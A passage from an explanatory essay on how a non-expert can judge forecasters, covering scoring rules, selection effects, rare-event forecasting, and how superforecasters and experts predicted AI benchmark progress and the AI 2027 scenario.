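| 56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 77% |

About seven scored questions therefore predict accuracy as well as step size does. Three predict it as well as the frequency of revisions does, and two as well as a set of intelligence tests. A single scored question is more informative than an AOT questionnaire. But a GJP score on one question averages daily scores, so it reflects more than one guess. A pundit's single correct remark is therefore less informative.

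The formula fits other data fairly well. Himmelstein and colleagues' paid workers answered 55 questions on average, or about 27 in each half of the season. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.59 between the halves, and the actual correlation was 0.54. Their volunteers answered only about seven questions per half. For them the formula predicts a correlation of 0.27, and the actual one was 0.36.

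The calculation assumes that all questions are equally informative, that skill doesn't change, and that luck on one question is independent of luck on another. The last assumption is the least likely to hold for AI forecasts. Seven forecasts about AI products in the same year may all depend on whether progress sped up that year, and would then be closer to one question than to seven. The weaker correlations between GJP's seasons also suggest that old records lose some value, though nobody has reported whether step size predicts accuracy a year later any better than they do.

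The estimate of seven scored questions also depends on the figure of 56 questions per half. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the halves as averaging 21.5 questions, apparently because they count only the questions on which people revised a forecast. If 21.5 were the right number, about three scored questions would match step size.

Measuring step size also takes a long record. The correlation of 0.45 comes from about 21 revised questions per person. If a novice can see an expert's revisions on only five questions, the correlation falls to about 0.35 by the same formula. That gives her a 61% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 63% from five scored questions. But she can measure step size before the answers are known.

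### Informal records

Few public experts have taken part in a forecasting tournament, so a novice usually has to put together a record from articles and interviews. Many of the claims there are too vague to score. AI Impacts reports that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy took it as more encouraging. If the invasion had succeeded, the same phrase could have counted as a correct prediction.

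Selection is just as serious a problem. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make seven predictions by tossing a coin. About eight of them will get all seven right, and journalists will introduce those eight as the people who saw it coming. The earlier calculation for seven questions applies only to a forecaster chosen before anyone looks at the results, not to someone who became known because of them. Experts also remember their successes better than their failures, and they choose which subjects to make predictions about.

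A novice can reduce this problem by deciding which predictions to count before checking how any of them turned out. For example, she could count every dated, checkable prediction in an expert's newsletter from two particular years, including those the expert never mentions again.

She would still need to allow for how hard each expert's questions were. Tournament organizers compare people who answered the same questions, but two public experts have rarely done so. She could instead compare each prediction with a simple alternative available on the same day, such as a betting price or the frequency of similar events. Giving 95% to something everyone expected is very weak evidence of skill.

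Short records also reward overconfidence. Suppose the favored answer on each of five questions has an 80% chance of being right. One forecaster says 80% every time, and another says 100%. The second has a 33% chance of being right on all five and getting the better average score. With 20 questions, his chance of getting the better average score falls to 7%. The winner of a small contest, or an expert known for a few bold predictions, is therefore often someone who overstated his certainty and got lucky.

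Even a good track record covers only the kinds of questions that have already been answered, so it may not carry over to long-run risks from AI.

### Short tests

Researchers have also tried to measure forecasting ability in one sitting. In Cooke's method, people answer factual questions and state how confident they are in each answer, so researchers can check their calibration immediately. Himmelstein and colleagues tried this with a political quiz. People who were more overconfident on the quiz made less accurate forecasts, but the correlation was only about 0.15 in both seasons. At that correlation, a novice who used the quiz to choose between two forecasters would have about a 55% chance of picking the more accurate one.

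Tests of coherence have predicted accuracy better. Coherent probabilities follow the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100% across all possible answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that an 18-item coherence test by Ho correlated with accuracy at 0.50, and a nine-item version at 0.39. Choosing whichever of two people scored higher on the longer test would identify the better forecaster 67% of the time, about as often as ten scored questions would in GJP. But this evidence comes from only 75 people forecasting 11 questions. With so few people, the longer test's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.65.

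Bennett and Steyvers included some questions that had no correct answer and recorded who skipped them. Skipping them correlated with accuracy at 0.46, perhaps because people who notice that a question is impossible to answer also know the limits of their knowledge on ordinary questions.

A shorter test can predict accuracy about as well as a longer one. Himmelstein and colleagues used 106 test and questionnaire items in 2018, which took 51 minutes on average. They cut these to 36 for 2019, and the correlation with later accuracy fell only from 0.22 to 0.21.

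These tests help a novice only if experts agree to take them and publish the results. She can partly check coherence without a test, though, by looking at probabilities that experts have already published. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, at least one number must be wrong, because the longer period includes the shorter one. She needs no technical knowledge to find such a slip, but one slip is much weaker evidence than a low score on 18 items.

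## Who foresees rare, transformative changes?

Almost all the evidence on forecasting habits comes from questions with uncertain but unexceptional answers. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the GJP tournament's sponsor picked questions that expert question writers judged 10% to 90% likely to resolve "yes". The tournament therefore barely tested forecasts of events that experts consider very unlikely, and many people put AI catastrophe in that group.

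In most years the world changes little, so a forecaster can get good average scores by expecting little change, without showing that she could recognize a break with the past. A hedgehog might recognize one sooner than a fox because she doesn't average her one idea with others. Suppose a fox gives equal weight to five considerations. If four of them suggest a 2% chance of an upheaval and the fifth suggests 80%, the fox forecasts about 18%. A hedgehog who considers only the fifth forecasts 80%, which is much better if that consideration is decisive this time.

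But she will also say 80% whenever her favorite consideration points to an upheaval and turns out not to matter. Gardner and Tetlock described this trade-off between hedgehogs' spectacular hits and their many false alarms.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine 100 possible upheavals, two of which happen. A cautious forecaster gives those two a 20% chance and the other 98 a 0.5% chance. A bold forecaster gives 90% to twenty upheavals, including the two that happen, and 0.5% to the rest. Their average Brier scores are

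Cautious: (2 × 1.28 + 98 × 0.00005) ÷ 100 = 0.026

Bold: (2 × 0.02 + 18 × 1.62 + 80 × 0.00005) ÷ 100 = 0.292

The bold forecaster's score is eleven times worse, almost entirely because of her 18 false alarms.

A reader who can take precautions may instead care about how much she loses by acting on the forecasts. Suppose she loses 1 unit if she takes unnecessary precautions, 100 if an upheaval happens and she has taken none, and nothing extra if she takes precautions against a real upheaval. The table shows her total loss if she acts only on forecasts above 50%, or on all forecasts above 1%. The last row shows the result if the cautious forecaster had also given the two real upheavals a 0.5% chance.

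| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Cost, acting above 50% | Cost, acting above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.026 | 200 | 0 |
| Bold | 0.292 | 18 | 18 |
| Cautious, with 0.5% on everything | 0.040 | 200 | 200 |

A reader who acts only when a forecast reaches 50% never acts on the cautious forecaster's advice and is unprepared for both upheavals, so she is better off with the bold forecaster. If she instead acts on any forecast above 1%, she can follow the cautious forecaster and act before both upheavals, with no false alarms.

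If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Someone who waits for 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, and she would gain more by lowering her threshold than by switching to the bold forecaster.

In the last row, the cautious forecaster cannot tell which upheavals are coming. Her average score worsens only from 0.026 to 0.040, which is still seven times better than the bold forecaster's, but her forecasts are now useless for deciding where to take precautions. The reader would do better to ignore them and prepare for all 100 upheavals, at a cost of 98, and better still to follow the bold forecaster, at a cost of 18.

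The bold forecaster discriminates well but is badly calibrated, since only two of her twenty 90% forecasts came true. A reader who knew this could replace each 90% with 10%. The corrected forecasts would score 0.036, slightly better than forecasting 0.5% for everything. But the reader needs a complete list of her forecasts to make that correction, including the 18 misses that everyone has forgotten.

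The case for hedgehogs therefore depends on whether careful forecasters give higher probabilities to the upheavals that happen than to those that don't. If they do, even a 20% forecast is enough of a warning. Brier scores are a poor test of this because they change little when a forecaster misses a rare event. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers mention an alternative that penalizes such misses severely, the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On this score, the cautious forecaster's average triples from 0.037 to 0.111 when she misses the two upheavals, but the bold forecaster still does worst, at 0.42.

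### Why a correct bold call can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a dramatic event may indicate poor judgment. They derive this from a mathematical model of forecasting and report that two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists are consistent with it. People who make such predictions nevertheless usually gain a reputation for foresight.

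NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarizes the explanation, which is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Suppose the success of new products varies around a mean with a standard deviation of 1. Before each launch, a forecaster sees a signal that equals the product's true success plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of a signal's distance from the mean is random error, so a rational forecaster predicts success only half as far from the mean as the signal.

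To predict a hit of 2 or more, the rational forecaster needs a signal of at least 4, which happens for about one product in 430. A forecaster who overreacts by taking signals at face value needs a signal of only 2 or more, which happens for about one in 13. For a product that really is a hit of 2.5, the rational forecaster has a 7% chance of predicting at least 2, and the overreacting forecaster has a 69% chance. If both types are equally common, about ten out of eleven people who predict that hit are overreacting. But across all products, the overreacting forecasters' average squared error is twice that of the rational ones.

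Denrell and Fang took their survey data from the Wall Street Journal's regular poll of about 50 economists, who predicted figures such as inflation and unemployment. Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?* that they analysed predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a prediction as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record on extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, and the highest proportion of them, "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

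One example is Sung Won Sohn, then the chief executive of a bank holding company. After visiting a firm that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, he raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while others expected both to weaken. He finished first in the survey that year, after finishing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous years.

The survey covers forecasts of fairly ordinary numbers. If the average forecast for inflation is 2.5%, a forecast of 3% already counts as extreme. The three years of data also end before the financial crisis. The survey can therefore show that economists who often depart from the consensus tend to be inaccurate, but not who foresees an upheaval.

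The argument is weaker for upheavals that give more warning, because a correct prediction counts against a forecaster only when informed people had little reason to make it. Suppose there are 900 careful economists and 100 alarmists, and half of the alarmists predict a crash in any given year, whatever the evidence. If a crash comes after signs so faint that only 5% of the careful economists predicted it, 45 of them were right, along with 50 alarmists. Alarmists are then 53% of the people who were right. But if the signs were clear enough that 30% of the careful economists predicted the crash, 270 of them were right, and alarmists are only 16% of the people who were right.

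Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, became famous for warning in 2006 of the housing bust and recession. Keohane lists some of his later predictions. In October 2008 he said governments would have to close the markets for a week or two. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 all year, and it ended the year just under $80. In March 2009 he said the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, and it closed above 1,115. Roubini was too pessimistic in this period. But Keohane picked these predictions knowing they had failed, so they are no fairer a sample of Roubini's judgment than his one great success.

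### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Choosing forecasts by their outcomes distorts comparisons even when nobody overreacts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything knowable in advance. The second had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
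|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Ideal plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the second forecaster's errors are four times as large as the ideal forecaster's. Among the most extreme outcomes they are smaller, because someone who always predicts very high values will be close whenever very high values occur. An observer who starts paying attention only after a disaster sees only the errors for extreme outcomes, shown in the right-hand column.

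*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people judge a forecaster only after crises and catastrophes, she gains by exaggerating the probability of such events. She looks prescient if one happens, and nobody checks her forecast if none does.

Forecasters can be punished for failing to warn of a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. An expert who remembers this case has a reason to overstate a danger she considers small. AI researchers also face pressure to understate dangers, since an employer may dislike public warnings about its products.

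Lerch and colleagues show that the distortion disappears if an observer sorts forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. A novice could collect every time an expert gave a dramatic event at least a 50% chance and count how often those events occurred. For an expert who warns of AI catastrophe, this means including earlier warnings about other technologies and other dates.

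### Yes/no forecasts and real losses

Even a perfect record on yes/no questions doesn't show that a forecaster can predict how bad an event will be. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Tetlock and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb distinguish yes/no predictions from real exposures, where the gain or loss can take many values. They argue that rare, extreme events and model errors affect forecasts of real exposures much more than yes/no forecasts. A yes/no forecast can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points, while a loss may have no practical upper limit.

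Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes someone who expects a market to rise but bets against it because a fall would be large. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, it will probably rise, but the average result is a loss of 2.3%. A trader who always bets on the likelier direction would be right 70% of the time and still go broke.

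People can also predict an event correctly and still make a bad decision. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, recounts Taleb's example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which tried to protect itself against a property "collapse" in 2007, before prices began to fall. The bank predicted the direction correctly but didn't allow for how deep a collapse could be. Taleb and Tetlock warn that using yes/no bets to protect against losses of varying size can be disastrous.

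The same problem affects forecasts about AI. Two experts might both give a 5% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people. One thinks such a disaster would probably kill about two million, and the other thinks it would probably kill everyone. They will always get the same Brier score on this question, although their views would justify very different precautions.

Taleb and Tetlock could not reconcile their approaches. In 2022, Taleb and several co-authors called superforecasting research a "masquerade" because it used contests to assess extreme risks. For such risks, they recommended extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest outcomes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that GJP set out to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities on questions that would be resolved soon, not to assess extreme risks. They compared the criticism to dismissing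 a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

Tetlock and his co-authors also separate a forecaster's skill from the decision of when to raise the alarm. A forecaster who lowers the threshold for raising it, with no change in skill, catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. A more skilled forecaster can catch the same number of real threats with fewer false alarms. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves loosely based on GJP's data. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise the alarm on 16% of the harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters on 31%.

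The table applies their figures to 1,000 possible upheavals, 20 of which happen. A miss is again treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters | Cost, superforecasters | Cost, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 1,157 | 1,304 |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 810 | 977 |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 902 | 961 |

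Superforecasters do better in every row. But someone who follows ordinary forecasters and takes precautions readily has a lower cost (961) than someone who follows superforecasters and waits for a clear warning (1,157). Taking precautions against everything would cost 980, so ordinary forecasters' advice is worth very little at these costs.

These figures are probably too favorable to superforecasters, because they are based on the assumption that skill on questions in the 10 to 90% range carries over to events with a 2% chance. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how well their selection and training work for extreme risks. They add that neither they nor their critics know how rare events must be before the methods stop helping.

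Their main objection to Taleb is that precaution also requires probabilities. Anyone can invent a story in which a new technology destroys the world, and critics have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. If a society refuses to judge which stories are more probable, whoever tells the worst one can veto any technology. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they apply their precautionary rule only to systemic risks of a particular mathematical kind. But someone still has to decide whether a new technology poses that kind of risk, and much of the expert disagreement about AI is over that question.

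### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock's older research includes a small test of long-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely it was that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and also asked them about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

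Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with other respondents. Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 counted as specialists in borders. The table gives Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2 and discrimination, which is the chance that a forecast for a case where the change happened was higher than one for a case where it didn't. Guessing would give a discrimination of 50%.

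| | Nuclear, specialists | Nuclear, others | Borders, specialists | Borders, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.068 | 0.114 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| Discrimination, 5 years | 98% | 93% | about 86% | about 86% |
| Discrimination, 25 years | 97% | 89% | about 75% | about 75% |

Specialists made clearly better forecasts about nuclear weapons, and their lead grew with the length of the forecast. They had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where everyone's forecasts were much worse over longer periods.

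Tetlock and colleagues found that everyone overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but specialists did so less than the others. The researchers had suspected instead that specialists would exaggerate the danger they study, because doing so makes their work look important.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, gives forecasts for individual countries that show where the specialists' advantage came from. For the three countries that went on to test nuclear weapons, the specialists' average 25-year forecasts were 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, while the other forecasters' averages were between 51% and 54%. Specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for Iraq (37% against 49%), Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and most of the remaining countries. Their worst false alarm was Iran, at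 52%.

The specialists therefore made bold forecasts about the right countries, as a defender of hedgehogs would hope. But the political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists were the ones relying on one big idea, the theory that any state with dangerous neighbors and enough technology will eventually build a bomb. A specialist would also know about domestic politics and sanctions that hold governments back. Tetlock and his co-authors agree that the better forecasters were probably foxes, but this is a conjecture because nobody measured the forecasters' thinking styles.

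The sample of events is also very small, since only three countries changed status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. Tetlock and his co-authors calculate that a government that acted whenever a specialist gave a five-year forecast of at least 30% would have anticipated 82% of new nuclear powers, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But only Pakistan's change fell within a five-year window, so the 82% probably means that nine of the eleven specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan at least 30%.

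The result also depends on how history happened to go. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Respondents could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. The data therefore can't show whether anyone could distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk, which forecasters of rare catastrophes have to do.

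Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, suggests why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. A country that wants a nuclear weapon must take a well-defined series of steps, and a specialist knows what to look for. Borders change for many different reasons, so knowledge of one case helps little with the next. Where causes are very regular, generalists can see them too. By this reasoning, AI specialists should have an advantage in forecasting the parts of their subject with regular patterns, such as how performance grows with computing power. It is less clear that they have an advantage in forecasting how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system.

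### Does being early count?

People admire visionaries for seeing changes before others do, but ordinary forecasting scores take little account of timing. If researchers average a person's errors from her first forecast onward, she can improve her score by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. GJP's method of filling in scores for missing days reduces this advantage, but according to *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025), waiting can still improve her score because the group's forecasts also get better over time.

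Schuler and colleagues propose a score in which errors count more the later they occur. Suppose Carla forecasts an event at 20%, then 50%, then 90%, while David forecasts it at 90%, then 50%, then 20%, and the event happens. Both score 0.60 if their forecasts are weighted equally, but with weights of 1, 2 and 3, Carla scores 0.39 and David 0.81, where lower is better. Schuler and colleagues argue that someone who is right early, when there is little evidence, and wrong later, when there is more, was probably lucky at first.

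Several such scores were tried on data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament. Superforecasters stood out most clearly on the score that gives errors steadily more weight over time. Training and teamwork improved ordinary Brier scores in the Good Judgment Project (GJP), but they may not improve this kind of foresight.

The new score is meant to measure skill, but the most skilled forecaster isn't always the most useful. A government that needs ten years to prepare for a technology gains much more from a correct forecast in the first year than from one in the ninth. David's first forecast could have been more valuable to such a government than anything Carla said, even if he was lucky. But the government can't tell in the first year which early forecasts are the lucky ones.

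### An early bet on deep learning

Geoffrey Hinton, who considers a 10% chance of human extinction from AI not unreasonable, is known for recognizing early the promise of neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many simple connected units. He worked on them for decades when most AI researchers preferred other methods. In 2012, a network that he and two students built won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then became the dominant method in AI.

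Hinton's commitment to a research program included no probability or deadline, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has studied past long-range forecasts, says vague wording is often a bigger problem in these than in short-range forecasts.

The choice of deadline would have greatly affected how accurate a forecaster looked. Suppose someone had bet every year from 1986 to 2011 that neural networks would have their breakthrough within five years. If the 2012 contest counts as the breakthrough, that person would have lost the first 21 bets and won the last five. If every bet had instead had a deadline of 2015, all 26 would have won.

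Other researchers were similarly persistent but less successful. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began a project to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand, and he pursued it for decades. Today's leading AI systems learn from data instead. Before 2012, an outsider who admired persistence in an unfashionable idea would have had little reason to prefer Hinton to Lenat.

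Hinton also made a more precise prediction that failed. In 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Five years later, programs could match radiologists on some narrow tasks, but hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. He had apparently judged the technology's direction correctly but underestimated how much of the job isn't reading images.

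Hinton's early bet on neural networks gives a novice some evidence that he understands what they can learn to do. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what people do with the technology and whether they can control it. His prediction about radiologists went wrong at a similar step, when he inferred what would happen in the world from what a program can do.

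## Did the most accurate forecasters predict AI progress well?

Hinton's record covers one person and a few loosely worded predictions. Since 2025, researchers have also been able to compare the forecasts of whole groups with what AI systems later did. One group was superforecasters, who had forecast accurately on other subjects. If that skill carries over to AI, they should have predicted its progress well.

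### The first results from the existential risk tournament

The broadest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast and debate threats to humanity. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

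The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI outcomes that happened. The last column shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
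| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts were also wrong, though by less than the superforecasters. Scored as yes/no forecasts, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad result would get Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, far worse than the 0.50 for a forecast of 50%.

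However, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. A novice would have gained far more by combining forecasts than by choosing a group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of the participants.

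Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even the median forecast did no better than extending the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change.

Both groups instead overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

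Specialists in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may just have shared a common tendency to expect a lot from one's own field. The XPT results fit either explanation. Tetlock's nuclear specialists didn't have this tendency, though.

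### Why four AI outcomes are weak evidence

The ratios in the table show how strongly each outcome favors the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios could be multiplied together, giving about 65. A novice who began by thinking that either group was equally likely to have the better view of AI progress would then be 98% sure that the experts did.

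But the four outcomes are closely related, because they all depend on how well AI systems answer difficult test questions. An advance in language models that raises one score will usually raise the others. If language models had improved slowly after 2022, superforecasters would probably have looked better on all four questions. If a single surprise about language models explains all four outcomes, they count as roughly one, with a ratio of about 3, and the novice should be only about 75% sure. The right figure is between these extremes, probably closer to the lower one.

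The way questions resolve also favors people who expected fast progress. The Olympiad question asked in which year AI would win a gold medal, and it could have an answer by 2025 only because AI succeeded early. If AI had failed that summer, the question would have stayed open, and forecasters who had expected success by then would not yet have looked wrong. The same applies to the tournament's question about when the first advanced AI will become publicly known, which is still open.

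### Other contests and the 2026 panel reports

Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts by superforecasters from the company Hypermind were furthest below the actual results. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

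*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that, in the same contests, experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Which group underestimated it more may depend on the year and on who counts as an expert. Either way, the contests add less to the XPT results than they seem to, because both used MATH and MMLU.

The institute's expert panel answered a newer set of questions about AI research between 20 November and 20 December 2025. One was about the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts. The institute concluded that the median expert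 is substantially underestimating AI progress.

This is a clear miss, but a smaller one than the percentages make it look. The test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the report, so 33% means five solved problems and 14% means about two. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved two more than all of them combined. A careful forecaster would have allowed for luck, because one lucky solution raises the score by almost seven points, and the question counts the highest score even if later models do worse on new problems.

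The superforecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030, so some people with strong general records did foresee rapid progress on this test. On most of the panel's questions, experts and superforecasters make similar forecasts. Where they differ, experts tend to expect more progress, as they did in the XPT. After underestimating progress, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

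ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters. In early 2026 the institute also published a survey asking superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest in the matter, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" is the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers.

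AI systems have since nearly matched or matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. For a system entered by the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size between equally accurate forecasters. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Nobody can score the forecasts of when AI will clearly beat superforecasters until it does.

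### Forecasters who expected too much

The best-documented errors in the other direction come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI risk podcast, co-author Eli Lifland says the group wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Its overall pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, though Lifland expected slower progress.

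The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. The table shows some of the individual predictions.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
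| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was the most clearly mistaken of these. The best score was 72% when the group made its prediction. The group expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. By the group's measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at the pace predicted by a central version of its model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in a graph that the group had published with an error.

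The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew roughly as predicted, so the group averaged within categories first to keep computing power from dominating the result. That is reasonable if the aim is to track what AI can do, but the result is better treated as a range than as a measurement.

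The scenario predicted that coding would be automated about 21 months after publication, in early 2027. If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65), until late 2027. Superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay both further.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation. Dropping the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the poor one for SWE-bench, may have raised the estimate, while dropping the late-2025 forecasts of computing power may have lowered it.

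One component shows how hard such grading is. The group predicted how much AI would speed up research at AI companies, which nobody can observe directly. Progress on this measure was graded at only 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply on the website Second Thoughts, a member of the group explains that this is mostly because the group now thinks the speedup was smaller at the start than it had believed. Suppose forecasters think AI makes researchers 10% faster and predict that this will rise to 30%, but later conclude that it rose from 0 to 20%. The gain was the 20 points they predicted, but measured from their original starting point of 10%, it was only 10 points, or half the predicted pace.

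The group also graded its own work, although it published the figures behind the grades. It judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace for 2025, but conceded that one passage about how companies train their models to follow written rules was already true when it was written. By August the group had found clearer failures. Its largest numerical miss was on public concern about AI, which a survey showed had not increased. It had also seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

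Some people expected far more from AI in 2025 than *AI 2027* did. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, that year. None did, so his Brier score was 0.72, worse than if he had said 50%. The list also includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it rates as mostly false.

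### A survey of people who expect rapid progress

Striking predictions chosen after the fact are weak evidence of how well people who expect rapid progress forecast in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a fairer sample, because 421 people answered the same questions in advance. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

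| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
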